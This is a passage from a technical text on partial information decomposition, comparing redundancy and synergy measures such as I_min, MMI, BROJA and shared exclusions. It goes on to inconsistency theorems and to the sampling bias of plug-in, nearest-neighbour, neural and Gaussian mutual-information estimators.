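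The parts in PID, Williams and Beer's decomposition, are called atoms. With two inputs there are four: redundant information (Red), information unique to each input (Unq1 and Unq2) and synergistic information (Syn). The atoms have to satisfy

I(X1;Y) = Red + Unq1,

I(X2;Y) = Red + Unq2,

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn.

The joint distribution determines the three left-hand sides, but there are four unknowns on the right. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives Syn − Red, which is the interaction information, so the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy and not the size of either. Subtracting only the second gives

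I(X1;Y|X2) = Unq1 + Syn.

Conditional mutual information therefore combines what only X1 provides with what X1 provides only in company with X2.

The three equations have more than one solution, because they still hold if you add the same amount to Red and Syn and subtract it from both unique atoms. A PID for two inputs therefore needs one more number, which usually comes from a definition of redundancy.

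If no atom may be negative, redundancy cannot exceed the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y), and it cannot be less than the larger of zero and the negative of the interaction information. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) credits these limits to Goodwell and Kumar and uses them to compare the competing definitions. For the earlier examples, the limits in bits are as follows:

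| Case | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs copy Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X1 exclusive-or X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1 AND X2 | 0 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Two readings of Y, each 90% reliable | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0 to 0.211 | 0 to 0.211 |
| Y records both of two independent bits | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Triadic or dyadic system | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

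Van Santen and colleagues prove that the range shrinks to a single point exactly when one input gives no information about the target, or none beyond what the other input gives. Copies and exclusive-or meet this condition, so every non-negative measure decomposes them the same way. Papers most often introduce the subject with these examples, which can give the impression that the decomposition is settled.

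### Four definitions

In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to the missing definition and report no consensus. Four of them cover most of the ideas in use.

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, looks at each value of the target separately. The information that input Xi gives about one particular value y is

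I(Xi;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over the values x of the input. The redundancy is the smaller of the two inputs' amounts, averaged over the target:

Red = Σ p(y) min{ I(X1;Y=y), I(X2;Y=y) }.

The bank approves a loan only when an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record. An approved applicant must therefore have a steady income, and knowing this raises the probability of approval from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives 1 bit. For a refusal, income gives 0.082 bits on average. The credit record gives the same amounts, so the minimum for each decision equals the amount either input gives, and the redundancy is (1/4)(1) + (3/4)(0.082) = 0.311 bits. This is all the information either input gives on its own, so the unique atoms are zero and the remaining 0.5 bits of the joint information are synergy.

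Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y), the upper limit in the table above, without considering each target value separately. This assumes by convention that the less informative input has no unique information. MMI often agrees with I_min, but not when the inputs are informative about different values of the target. Suppose Y has three equally likely values, X1 shows only whether Y is 0, and X2 shows only whether Y is 2. Each input gives 0.918 bits about Y, so MMI gives a redundancy of 0.918 bits. I_min uses the less informative input for each value of Y and gives 0.585 bits.

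The measure of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay (2014), which others call BROJA after their initials, starts from unique information. Its authors assumed that the unique information of an input depends only on how each input relates to the target by itself, that is, on the joint distribution of X1 and Y and that of X2 and Y. Many joint distributions of all three variables are consistent with those two. The unique information of X1 is the smallest value of the conditional mutual information among them:

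Unq1 = min over Q of I_Q(X1;Y|X2),

where Q runs over all distributions that keep the (X1,Y) and (X2,Y) pairs as they are.

For the bank, one such distribution describes a town where half the applicants have neither a steady income nor a clean record, the other half have both, and the bank approves half of those with both. Someone who studied only incomes and decisions, or only records and decisions, could not tell this town from the original one. Here the credit record always matches the income, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the decision. The minimum is therefore 0, and the decomposition is again 0.311 redundant, 0 unique and 0.5 synergistic.

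Under this definition, the unique information of X1 is zero exactly when adding random noise to X2, without using Y, can produce a variable that relates to Y just as X1 does. By a theorem of David Blackwell, someone who knows X2 can then do at least as well as someone who knows X1 in every decision whose reward depends on Y.

The shared-exclusions measure is pointwise, which means that it assigns a redundancy to each individual case before averaging. Imagine two observers, one of whom sees only x1 and the other only x2. Each can be sure that "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2" is true, because it follows from what either of them sees. The redundancy for the case is the information that this shared statement gives about the actual target value:

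log₂ [ p(y | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(y) ].

If an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, the observers share the knowledge that at least one of the two is in order. This is true of three of the four kinds of applicant, and the bank approves one of those three, so the probability of approval rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives 0.415 bits. If the applicant has neither, the observers share the knowledge that at least one of the two is not in order. This guarantees a refusal, raising its probability from 3/4 to 1, which also gives 0.415 bits. If the applicant has a steady income but a bad record, the shared statement is "steady income or bad record". Three kinds of applicant fit it, and the bank refuses two of them, so the probability of the actual outcome, a refusal, falls from 3/4 to 2/3, which gives −0.170 bits. The opposite mixed case gives the same value. The average over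 the four kinds is 0.123 bits.

### Where the definitions agree and disagree

The table lists the parts of each decomposition in this order: redundant, unique to each input, synergistic. I_min and MMI share a column because they give the same values in all these cases.

| Case | I_min and MMI | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 AND X2 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.311 |
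| Y = X1 exclusive-or X2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Two readings of Y, each 90% reliable | 0.531, 0, 0.211 | 0.531, 0, 0.211 | 0.588, −0.057, 0.269 |
| Y records both of two independent bits | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Triadic system | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Dyadic system | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |

Only BROJA, the measure James and Crutchfield used for their main result, separates their two systems. They mention in a footnote that I_min gives both systems one redundant and one synergistic bit. MMI cannot separate the systems because it uses only mutual informations, which are the same in both. The shared-exclusions measure cannot either, because it uses only the probabilities of the observed values and of their combinations, which are also the same. So whether PID solves the problem that James and Crutchfield posed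 depends on which definition is used.

Three of the measures give AND a redundancy of 0.311, but their agreement does not make that the true value. One argument for some redundancy is that a missing income and a bad credit record are each enough for a refusal, so someone who sees only the income and someone who sees only the record can sometimes predict the same outcome. The argument against it is that the two inputs are independent in this example. Liardi and colleagues use the term "mechanistic redundancy" for redundancy that comes from the rule rather than from a correlation between the inputs. An interaction score cannot show this redundancy because AND's net value is positive. Replacing the inputs independently does not remove it.

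The opposing case comes from Hi-Fi, which compares the information an input gives alone with what it gives when other inputs are already known. Aghilar and colleagues developed a version for deployed models. Van Santen and colleagues show that, for two inputs, Hi-Fi sets redundancy to its lower limit, so AND has no redundancy, 0.311 unique bits per input and 0.189 synergistic bits. They also report that I_dep, a measure based on maximum-entropy models, gives AND a redundancy of 0.082 bits. The three mutual informations don't determine whether the 0.311 bits carried by each input have the same content, and Van Santen and colleagues consider both extremes defensible for AND.

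The two noisy readings raise the opposite difficulty. BROJA assigns them no unique information because each instrument relates to the truth in the same way. Yet the second reading adds 0.211 bits to the first, which BROJA must count as synergy. If the second instrument merely repeated the first one's reading, errors included, BROJA's redundancy would still be 0.531 bits and only the synergy would drop to zero. For the readings with independent errors, Hi-Fi instead gives 0.320 redundant bits, 0.211 unique bits per instrument and no synergy. An engineer deciding whether to keep a second instrument needs to know how much information it adds, and conditional mutual information gives the same 0.211 bits whichever decomposition is used.

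### The two-bit copy

The fourth row of the table, where the target records two independent bits, has caused more argument than any other example. Soon after Williams and Beer's paper, Harder, Salge and Polani objected that one input reveals only the first component of the target and the other only the second, so the two share no information about the target. I_min still gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each input provides 1 bit about every value of the target. In their view, I_min compares how much information the inputs provide without testing whether it is the same information.

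They proposed the identity property as a safeguard. It requires the redundancy to equal I(X1;X2) when the target consists of the two inputs themselves. If the inputs are independent, the redundancy must therefore be zero. BROJA gives zero in this case, but I_min, MMI and shared exclusions do not.

The objection seems less decisive when the target doesn't have two visible components. Suppose the bank converts the two bits into four loan grades, with A for a steady income and a clean record, B for a steady income alone, C for a clean record alone, and D for neither. Only the names have changed, but the target is now a single variable with four values. For a grade-A applicant, someone who sees only the income can rule out C and D, and someone who sees only the record can rule out B and D. Whether they have information in common depends on whether ruling out the same grade counts, and under the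 shared-exclusions measure it does. Ruling out D raises the probability of grade A from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives the 0.415 bits in the table.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, conclude from this that the identity property is not a universal requirement. They accept the criticism of I_min, since its formula compares only amounts of information, but a measure can violate the identity property without having this flaw. I find this persuasive, but it leaves an analyst with two incompatible notions of redundancy, and under one of them, the two-bit copy has no redundancy.

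### More than two inputs

With three inputs there are new kinds of atom, such as information available from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 only together. The information that X1 gives about the target then splits into five atoms: what all three inputs each provide, what X1 and X2 each provide but X3 does not, what X1 and X3 each provide but X2 does not, what X1 provides alone but X2 and X3 provide only together, and what X1 provides but X2 and X3 cannot, even together.

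Williams and Beer arranged the atoms in a lattice, ordered by how easily one can obtain the information. An atom's label lists groups of inputs, each of which is sufficient to provide the atom's information. No group on the list may contain another, because the larger group would be superfluous, so the list is what mathematicians call an antichain. Given a definition of redundancy that assigns a value to every list, one can compute the atoms from the bottom up by subtracting all the atoms below a list from its redundancy.

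For n inputs, the number of atoms is the Dedekind number M(n) minus two, which grows extremely fast, while the number of equations is 2ⁿ − 1.

| Inputs | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

A definition has to supply one missing number for two inputs and 7,548 for five. Even if an analyst could compute them all, a result with thousands of atoms would be hard to interpret. I_min and shared exclusions extend to more than two inputs, but BROJA in its original form does not.

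Researchers with many variables therefore tend to use summary measures. The best known is the O-information, which Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the difference between two ways of measuring the overall dependence in a set of variables V1, …, Vk:

[ Σ H(Vi) − H(V1,…,Vk) ] − [ H(V1,…,Vk) − Σ H(Vi | all the others) ].

The first bracket is the total correlation. The second is the dual total correlation, which is the part of the joint entropy that is not unique to any one variable. The O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates, the reverse of the sign convention used here for interaction information. With three variables, the O-information is the interaction information multiplied by −1.

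The O-information improves on the four-way interaction information, which is +1 for both copies and parity. If three inputs and a target are copies of one bit, the O-information is 3 − 1 = +2. If the target is the parity of three independent bits, it is 1 − 3 = −2. Calculating it takes only 2k + 1 entropies, so it can be used when a full decomposition is not possible.

The O-information still gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, not the amount of each. In James and Crutchfield's calculations, the two terms it subtracts both equal 3 bits for the triadic system and for the dyadic one, so it is zero for both systems. Like total correlation, it doesn't distinguish the inputs from the target.

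Connected information, another summary measure, does separate James and Crutchfield's systems. It is the entropy of the most random distribution that matches the real one on every pair of variables, minus the entropy of the real distribution. The difference is zero for the dyadic system, because the pairs account for all of the structure, and 1 bit for the triadic system, because the exclusive-or does not appear in any pair. This measure does not require a definition of redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues use it to distinguish synergy that follows from pairwise relationships from synergy that needs a three-way term, and they note that one can test for the three-way term with a standard likelihood-ratio test.

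### What the inconsistency theorems prove

After 19 attempts, one might suspect that the right definition does not exist. Several theorems confirm this for particular lists of requirements.

In their main theorem, Matthias and colleagues prove that no PID, even with just two inputs, has all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no atom is negative; relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing; and the target obeys a chain rule, so that the redundancy about a pair (T1,T2) equals the redundancy about T1 plus the redundancy about T2 given T1.

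The proof uses independent fair bits X1 and X2, their exclusive-or W, and the target (X1,W). If the redundancy is calculated for X1 first, the inputs share no information about it, because X2 is independent of X1. Once X1 is known, the input X1 adds nothing about W, so the inputs share no information about W either. The redundancy is 0 + 0 = 0. If W is first instead, neither input alone gives any information about it. Once W is known, each input determines X1, so both provide the same full bit. The redundancy is 0 + 1 = 1. The two results should agree, because both calculations use the same target with its components in a different order.

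I_min, MMI and BROJA do not satisfy the chain rule. For this target, BROJA's redundancy is 0 if the pair is decomposed all at once, but 1 if the decomposition starts with W and the parts are added. Explaining a model's two-part output one part at a time can therefore give a different total redundancy from explaining both parts together. The shared-exclusions measure satisfies the chain rule but has negative atoms.

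Accepting negative atoms does not by itself remove the contradiction. Matthias and colleagues show that it remains if one replaces non-negativity with two much weaker conditions: an input that gives no information about the target has no redundancy with another input, and two inputs that each determine the target share all the information about it. Shared exclusions violates the first condition. In the exclusive-or example, it assigns −0.585 bits of redundancy to two inputs that are individually uninformative. Suppose both bits are 0, so the target is 0. The shared statement "X1 = 0 or X2 = 0" leaves three possibilities, and only one gives the actual target value, so the statement lowers that value's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. The negative number can be coherently interpreted as shared knowledge that misleads the observers, but a reader who expects redundancy to mean duplicated evidence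 will misunderstand it.

An older theorem, by Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, shows that with three or more inputs, the identity property conflicts with the requirement that no atom be negative. Let X3 be the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, and let the target consist of all three. Each input gives 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits in total, so if no atom is negative, some of the inputs must overlap. But any two inputs are independent and together determine the target. The target is therefore a relabelled copy of any pair, and the identity property requires every pair to have zero overlap. Matthias and colleagues show that the theorem needs the identity property only for independent inputs, and they state the assumption about relabelling that was implicit in the original proof. With two inputs there is no contradiction, because BROJA satisfies all the requirements.

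Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, draw a more radical conclusion from the same example. They keep the identity property for independent inputs and Williams and Beer's requirements for redundancy, but do not require the atoms to sum to the total information. The atoms then add up to 3 bits, although the total information is 2 bits. They correct the sum by leaving out certain atoms in the special case where the target consists of the three inputs themselves, but no such rule works in general. To show this, they compare the example with a second system that contains three independent exclusive-or triples. Each input receives one bit from each triple, and the target takes one bit from each triple, a different input's bit every time. Under their requirements, this system has exactly the same atoms but 3 bits of total information, so no fixed selection of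 atoms can add up to the correct total in both systems.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, aim to remove the dependence on these requirements. They consider only targets built from components, where any group of inputs either determines a component completely or gives no information about it. Each component then belongs under one label of the lattice, apparently without any definition of redundancy. They again find two systems with identical atoms but different totals, and conclude that the labels are inadequate whatever axioms are used.

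I think this claim is too broad. Assigning each component its full entropy under its own label is a questionable choice when any two components determine the third. In the 2025 pair of systems, I_min instead assigns 1 bit to the atom for information that any two inputs provide when the total is 2 bits, and 2 bits to that atom when the total is 3. Its atoms differ between the systems and add up correctly in both, but it violates the identity property. The result is therefore evidence against combining the lattice with an intuitive reading of its labels, which is still a problem for anyone who hoped to read them that way.

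Matthias and colleagues also object to the proposed remedy of no longer requiring the atoms of X1 to add up to I(X1;Y). They argue that everything X1 provides is either available from other inputs or not, so if the atoms do not add up to the total, at least one of them does not measure the quantity it is named after, and the result is no longer a decomposition.

None of these theorems rules out measures that behave well on a limited class of distributions. Matthias and colleagues' proofs cover only discrete variables, so they might not apply to a measure defined only for continuous variables. The two-input case is also less problematic than cases with more inputs. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) presents closed-form formulas for two inputs which, according to its abstract, satisfy the full set of axioms and desirable properties. By Matthias and colleagues' theorem,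 that set cannot include all three of non-negativity, invariance under relabelling and the target chain rule.

### Choosing a measure and reporting the choice

In response to their own theorems, Matthias and colleagues argue that a researcher can choose a measure for its operational meaning, the concrete question it can be used to answer, even if it lacks some general property. For example, BROJA's connection with decisions may matter more to a user than a chain rule. They also cite infomorphic networks, in which artificial neurons learn by increasing or decreasing particular PID atoms. These networks perform well on several kinds of task, which shows that PID atoms can be useful as training objectives, but not that they correctly describe how information is divided among the inputs.

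The reply seems right to me for two inputs, where each of the main measures has a fairly clear use:

- If the question is whether X2 still helps someone who already has X1, the answer is I(X2;Y|X1), and no PID is necessary.
- If it is whether X2 could replace X1 in every decision that depends on Y, BROJA's unique information is the relevant quantity.
- If it is what two observers both know in a particular case, shared exclusions fits, and the report has to explain any negative values.
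- If it is how large redundancy or synergy could be without any atom becoming negative, MMI gives the maximum.

Hi-Fi gives the least synergy of any non-negative PID, so it suits a cautious claim of synergy. It also gives the most unique information, which makes it the least cautious choice for a claim of unique information. I_min is harder to recommend for two inputs, although its atoms stay non-negative for larger sets of inputs, which is a real advantage.

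The choice of measure can change which of two input pairs is more synergistic, and a table of synergies from a single measure would not show this. Suppose that for one pair, the target is the AND of the two inputs, and for the other, the target is a copy of both inputs. With BROJA, the AND pair has 0.5 bits of synergy and the copied pair has 0. With MMI, the AND pair still has 0.5 bits, but the copied pair has 1.

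A report should therefore start with the three mutual informations, which do not depend on the choice of PID definition, and then give the range that all non-negative PIDs allow. Positive interaction information guarantees some synergy, and negative interaction information guarantees some redundancy. If I(X1;Y) exceeds I(X2;Y), X1 has at least the difference as unique information. The range supports a claim of synergy but not redundancy for AND, and a claim of redundancy but not synergy for the two noisy readings.

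Any more specific finding depends on the measure, so the report should name the measure, explain why its meaning suits the question, and repeat the calculation with at least one measure from a different part of the range. A pointwise measure is a useful addition because it can fall outside the range. If the ranking of the pairs or the largest atom changes, the finding depends as much on the measure's definition as on the data. The report should also state the target and the input distribution, for the reasons given in the previous section.

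With more than two inputs, an analyst can often avoid the full lattice by merging the inputs into two groups, such as one input against all the rest, or medical history against laboratory results. Van Santen and colleagues confirm that the two-input limits hold for each such pair of groups. However, for 21% to 100% of random distributions with three or four inputs, depending on the type of distribution, no non-negative decomposition reached the lower limit for all pairs at once. Each grouping therefore needs its own decomposition, and an analyst shouldn't combine the results into a single decomposition of all the inputs.

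## Estimating the measures from samples

The examples so far started from known probabilities. An analyst with a real dataset or a trained model has only N samples and must estimate the information from them. Every decomposition uses three mutual informations, and the errors in their estimates do not cancel when the analyst subtracts one from another. The estimate for the pair of inputs usually has the largest error, so synergy can appear in a small sample when there is none.

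### Counting frequencies

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each combination of values occurs, divide by the number of samples N, and put the resulting frequencies into the formula. It suits inputs with few values. For a continuous input, an analyst first divides the input's range into bins and treats each bin as one value.

Plug-in estimates are too high on average. Suppose someone tosses two unrelated coins together 40 times. Among the tosses where the first coin lands heads, the second will rarely land heads exactly half the time. Any imbalance counts as positive information, whichever way it leans, so the errors do not average out. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) illustrates this with 5,000 simulated experiments of 40 trials each. The true value was 0 bits, but the average estimate was clearly above zero.

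For independent variables with |X| and |Y| possible values, the average excess is about

(|X|−1)(|Y|−1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The numerator is the number of cells in the table of counts that can still vary once the row and column totals are fixed. Each of these free cells adds about 1/(2N ln 2) bits. The formula comes from the classical statistical result that 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of free cells.

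Suppose an analyst has 1,000 samples, and two inputs with ten bins each are independent of each other and of a binary target. The two inputs have 100 combinations of bins, so the estimate for the pair has 99 free cells.

| Quantity | Free cells | Average estimate (bits) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X1;Y) | 9 | 0.006 | 0 |
| I(X2;Y) | 9 | 0.006 | 0 |
| I(X1,X2;Y) | 99 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Interaction information | 81 | 0.058 | 0 |

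The interaction information is almost a third of the 0.189 bits for the bank's AND rule, although both inputs are irrelevant. Changing the PID definition does not help, because every non-negative PID must assign these estimates between 0.058 and 0.065 bits of synergy. The analyst would need about 58,000 samples to bring the false interaction below 0.001 bits. Using three bins per input would reduce it to 0.003 bits, but coarse bins hide any pattern finer than a bin.

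Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied how this bias affects the terms of a PID. For both BROJA and MMI, they found that with S target values and R bins per input, the bias of the synergy grows as S·R²/N, while the bias of the redundancy grows at most as S·R/N. In some of their simulations, the true redundancy was larger than the true synergy, but uncorrected estimates from few trials were larger for the synergy.

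### Shuffling the target

A permutation test exposes the false synergy. The analyst shuffles the target values across the rows, leaving the inputs unchanged, and recomputes every quantity with the same bins and code. Shuffling removes any real relationship between inputs and target but keeps the sample size, the number of bins and the correlations among the inputs. The results of perhaps 1,000 shuffles form a null distribution, which shows what the method returns when the inputs and target are unrelated.

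In the ten-bin example, the shuffled interaction values average about 0.06 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The average is slightly above the formula's 0.058 because the formula is a large-sample approximation and each cell has only about five samples. The value from the original data falls in the middle of this distribution, so there is no evidence of synergy. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that match or exceed the original value, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles.

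This test only asks whether the inputs give any information about the target. If X1 is informative and X2 is not, shuffling the target destroys the information in X1 too, and the result does not show whether X2 added anything. Two narrower shuffles answer narrower questions:

- To test whether X2 adds information to X1, shuffle X2 only among rows with the same value of X1. This keeps the relationship between X1 and the target.
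- To test for a positive interaction, shuffle X2 only among rows with the same target value. This keeps both single scores but makes the inputs independent once the target is known, so the true interaction can't be positive.

When an analyst tests many pairs, some will also pass the test by luck. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten of these would pass even if all the inputs were irrelevant. One remedy is to compute the measure for every pair on each shuffle, record only the largest value, and compare the real results with the distribution of these maximums. If rows depend on each other, as patches of one image or successive readings of a sensor do, the analyst should shuffle them in whole blocks, because shuffling single rows makes the null distribution too narrow.

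### Corrections and error bars

The quickest correction is to subtract the bias given by the formula, but the analyst has to know how many combinations of input values can occur. If the two ten-bin inputs are copies of each other, only ten combinations occur, and subtracting the bias for 99 free cells would remove far too much. Subtracting the average of the shuffled values avoids this problem, but it tends to remove slightly too much when the inputs are informative. This is because shuffled data contain no information, and Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias of frequency counts is largest at low information levels.

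Their other correction, quadratic extrapolation, recomputes the PID on half and on a quarter of the data, fits a curve in 1/N through the results and extends it to an infinite sample. The corrected synergy still tends to be slightly too high. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two corrections, tuned on simulated data. With 512 samples and as many target values as bins, the combination gave accurate results for up to six bins per input, compared with two without correction. Their rule of thumb is that N should exceed 4·S·R². In the ten-bin example, this is 800, so 1,000 samples are enough only if the analyst corrects for the bias.

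A null distribution describes chance variation when the true information is zero, so it is not an error bar. For estimates from frequency counts, the standard error is the standard deviation of each case's contribution to the average, divided by √N, where N is the number of cases. Under the bank's AND rule, an applicant with both a steady income and a clean record contributes 0 bits to the interaction information, one with neither contributes −0.415, and one with only one of the two contributes 0.585. The average is 0.189 and the standard deviation is 0.423, so 1,000 applicants give 0.189 ± 0.013 bits. The bias is only 0.0007 bits here because each input has just two values. Near independence, the contributions all approach zero and this standard error becomes too small, so the analyst should rely on the null distribution there.

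Other estimators have no such formula, so the analyst has to repeat the whole calculation on different samples. Bootstrapping, which draws N rows from the data with replacement, is risky because repeated rows look like extra evidence of dependence and raise the estimate. Random subsets without repeated rows avoid this, but their smaller size increases the bias. Getting new samples is easier when explaining a model on an interventional distribution, because the analyst can draw as many new inputs as they like and run the model on them.

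### Nearest neighbours

Binning becomes impractical for continuous inputs with several dimensions, since ten bins in each of six dimensions already make a million cells. The most common alternative is the estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (KSG), which works with distances between samples. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain it in three steps:

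1. For each sample, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where two samples are near only if they are close in both X and Y.
2. Count the samples within that distance in X alone (nX) and in Y alone (nY).
3. Average over all samples: I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nX) + ψ(nY)⟩.

The estimate is in nats because the digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts the estimate to bits. If X and Y are closely related, most samples that are near in X are also near in Y, so the counts stay close to k and the estimate is high. If they are unrelated, many samples are near in X but far away in Y, so the counts are large and the estimate falls towards zero.

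The method assumes that the probability density hardly changes within each neighbourhood. This assumption fails in many dimensions, because even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend a k of 2, 3 or 4, because a larger k makes the estimate steadier but blurs fine structure.

They also adapted KSG to a continuous version of the shared-exclusions measure. To estimate redundancy, they count a sample as near if it is close in at least one input. On four known distributions, the estimates approached the true values as N grew, most slowly for the two with the most information. Unlike mutual information, this redundancy depends on the units of the inputs, even with unlimited data. For example, it changes if income is converted from dollars to thousands of dollars and the other input is left alone, so analysts have to report any rescaling.

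### Neural estimators

Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which PIDF uses, trains a network T to tell real pairs (x,y) from pairs in which y comes from a different sample. It maximises

E[T(x,y)] over real pairs − ln E[e^T(x,y)] over mismatched pairs.

The maximum over all possible functions T is the mutual information in nats. A real network only approximates this maximum, so in theory the result is a lower bound. In practice, a network can memorise its training samples, which can make the estimate too high, so the analyst should compute the final value on samples that the network has not seen.

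High information is hard to estimate this way because the second term depends heavily on mismatched pairs that happen to look real. If the true information is I nats, only about one mismatched pair in e^I looks real, or one in 22,000 at 10 nats. In InfoNCE, a related method, the network picks the true partner of x from K candidates, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates.

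When neural estimates are lower bounds, subtracting the estimates for the single inputs from the estimate for the pair gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. If the estimate for the pair falls short by more than the other two combined, the result understates synergy or makes it look like redundancy, which is the opposite of the error that counting produces.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on distributions with known mutual information of 0 to 10 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The table gives average errors for networks with 64 hidden units when X and Y have one dimension each.

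| Estimator | Error with 100 samples (nats) | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 1.92 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| InfoNCE | 3.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Adding data beyond the first thousand samples hardly reduced the error. Most of the remaining error came from high information values, which these methods' estimates cannot reach. When the true information was low, 500 samples were enough for good accuracy. The averages in the table therefore overstate the error for an interaction of a few tenths of a bit, but they also show that anyone studying such an interaction should test the estimator in that range.

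KSG was more accurate than the neural classifiers in low dimensions and took less time and memory. Its error on correlated normal variables, averaged over dimensions and information levels, was 1.80 nats with k = 1, 2.12 with k = 3 and 2.85 with k = 20. The lowest error came at an even smaller k than Ehrlich and colleagues recommend, probably because the benchmark includes many high information values, for which fine structure matters most. KSG could not be run on raw images because the distance calculations required too much computation.

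MINDE belongs to a newer family of estimators based on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It derives the mutual information from the difference between a model of the real pairs and a model in which X and Y are unrelated. MINDE performed best with high mutual information and many dimensions, but it needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when it had too few. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and that a method requiring more computation is not necessarily more accurate.

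### Gaussian formulas and normalizing flows

If all the variables together follow a multivariate normal distribution, the covariances determine the information exactly:

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [ det ΣX · det ΣY / det ΣXY ],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix and det is its determinant. For two single variables with correlation ρ, this is −½ log₂(1−ρ²). The formula needs far fewer samples than counting, but it detects only linear relationships. If X is a standard normal variable and Y = X², the correlation is zero and the formula gives 0 bits, although X determines Y. It also gives 0 bits for exclusive-or, in which all correlations among the three bits are zero.

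Gaussian estimates have a sampling bias too. If two irrelevant inputs and a target have 20 dimensions each, an estimate from 1,000 samples gives about 0.6 bits of joint information. Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias again affects synergy more than redundancy, and that the gap widens as the number of dimensions, d, increases. An earlier correction, described as heuristic in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023), left errors of up to 30–40% of the joint information in simulations. Lorenz and colleagues propose averaging two corrections. One subtracts the values from shuffled data, and the other draws new samples from the fitted normal distribution and measures how far the estimates from them exceed the fitted value. With more than 12d samples, the remaining error was negligible.

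On real data, the correction can change the result substantially. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) decomposed brain scans from eight people, with a visual area in the left or right hemisphere as the target. The correction reduced mean synergy from 73.4 to 23.6 bits for one target and from 72.2 to 23.7 bits for the other. If the correction is accurate, about two thirds of the apparent synergy was sampling bias, but the paper notes that the correction still needs validation at these sample sizes and dimensions.

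Normalizing flows extend the Gaussian formula to other distributions. A flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function. The analyst trains one flow to turn X into a normal variable and another to do the same for Y, then applies the formula to the transformed variables. The flows don't change the mutual information because they are invertible. But because the flows transform X and Y separately, they cannot always make the relationship between them Gaussian. In the example of Y = X², no pair of separate invertible functions can do so, because each value of Y corresponds to two values of X. Flow-PID applies the same idea to the inputs and target of a PID and has the same limitation.

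### Solving for the BROJA measure

After estimation, BROJA also requires finding a minimum over all distributions with the same input–target pairs. This is a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also the global one, so standard software can solve it reliably. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) offers two methods. CVX bins continuous inputs and solves the problem directly, which works for up to about 100 values per variable. BATCH approximates the solution for larger inputs such as images or text. It represents the candidate distributions with neural networks and repeatedly rescales them until they match the required pairs.

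Both methods reproduced the known decompositions of AND, OR and exclusive-or. These tests check the solver on binary variables, for which sampling bias hardly matters. Liang and colleagues also tested CVX on two continuous inputs with 50 bins each and a binary label, using a million samples. The formula gives a bias of no more than about 0.002 bits in the joint information. With 10,000 samples and the same bins, it gives 0.18 bits, nearly as much as the interaction information of AND.

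*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) provides software for three inputs. The software takes a table of probabilities and returns the atoms, along with a measure of how far each solution may be from the optimum. In an example based on AND, this measure was about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. If the probabilities are frequencies from 1,000 samples, the sampling error can easily be a million times larger, so a tiny solver error is not evidence that the result is accurate.

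In *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, Kolchinsky (2026) derives a formula for the BROJA synergy of two Gaussian inputs. The formula requires no search and can handle 1,000 dimensions. The tests measured its speed on known distributions. Under the rule of Lorenz and colleagues, estimating the covariances well enough for 1,000 dimensions would require more than 12,000 samples.

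### Infinite information

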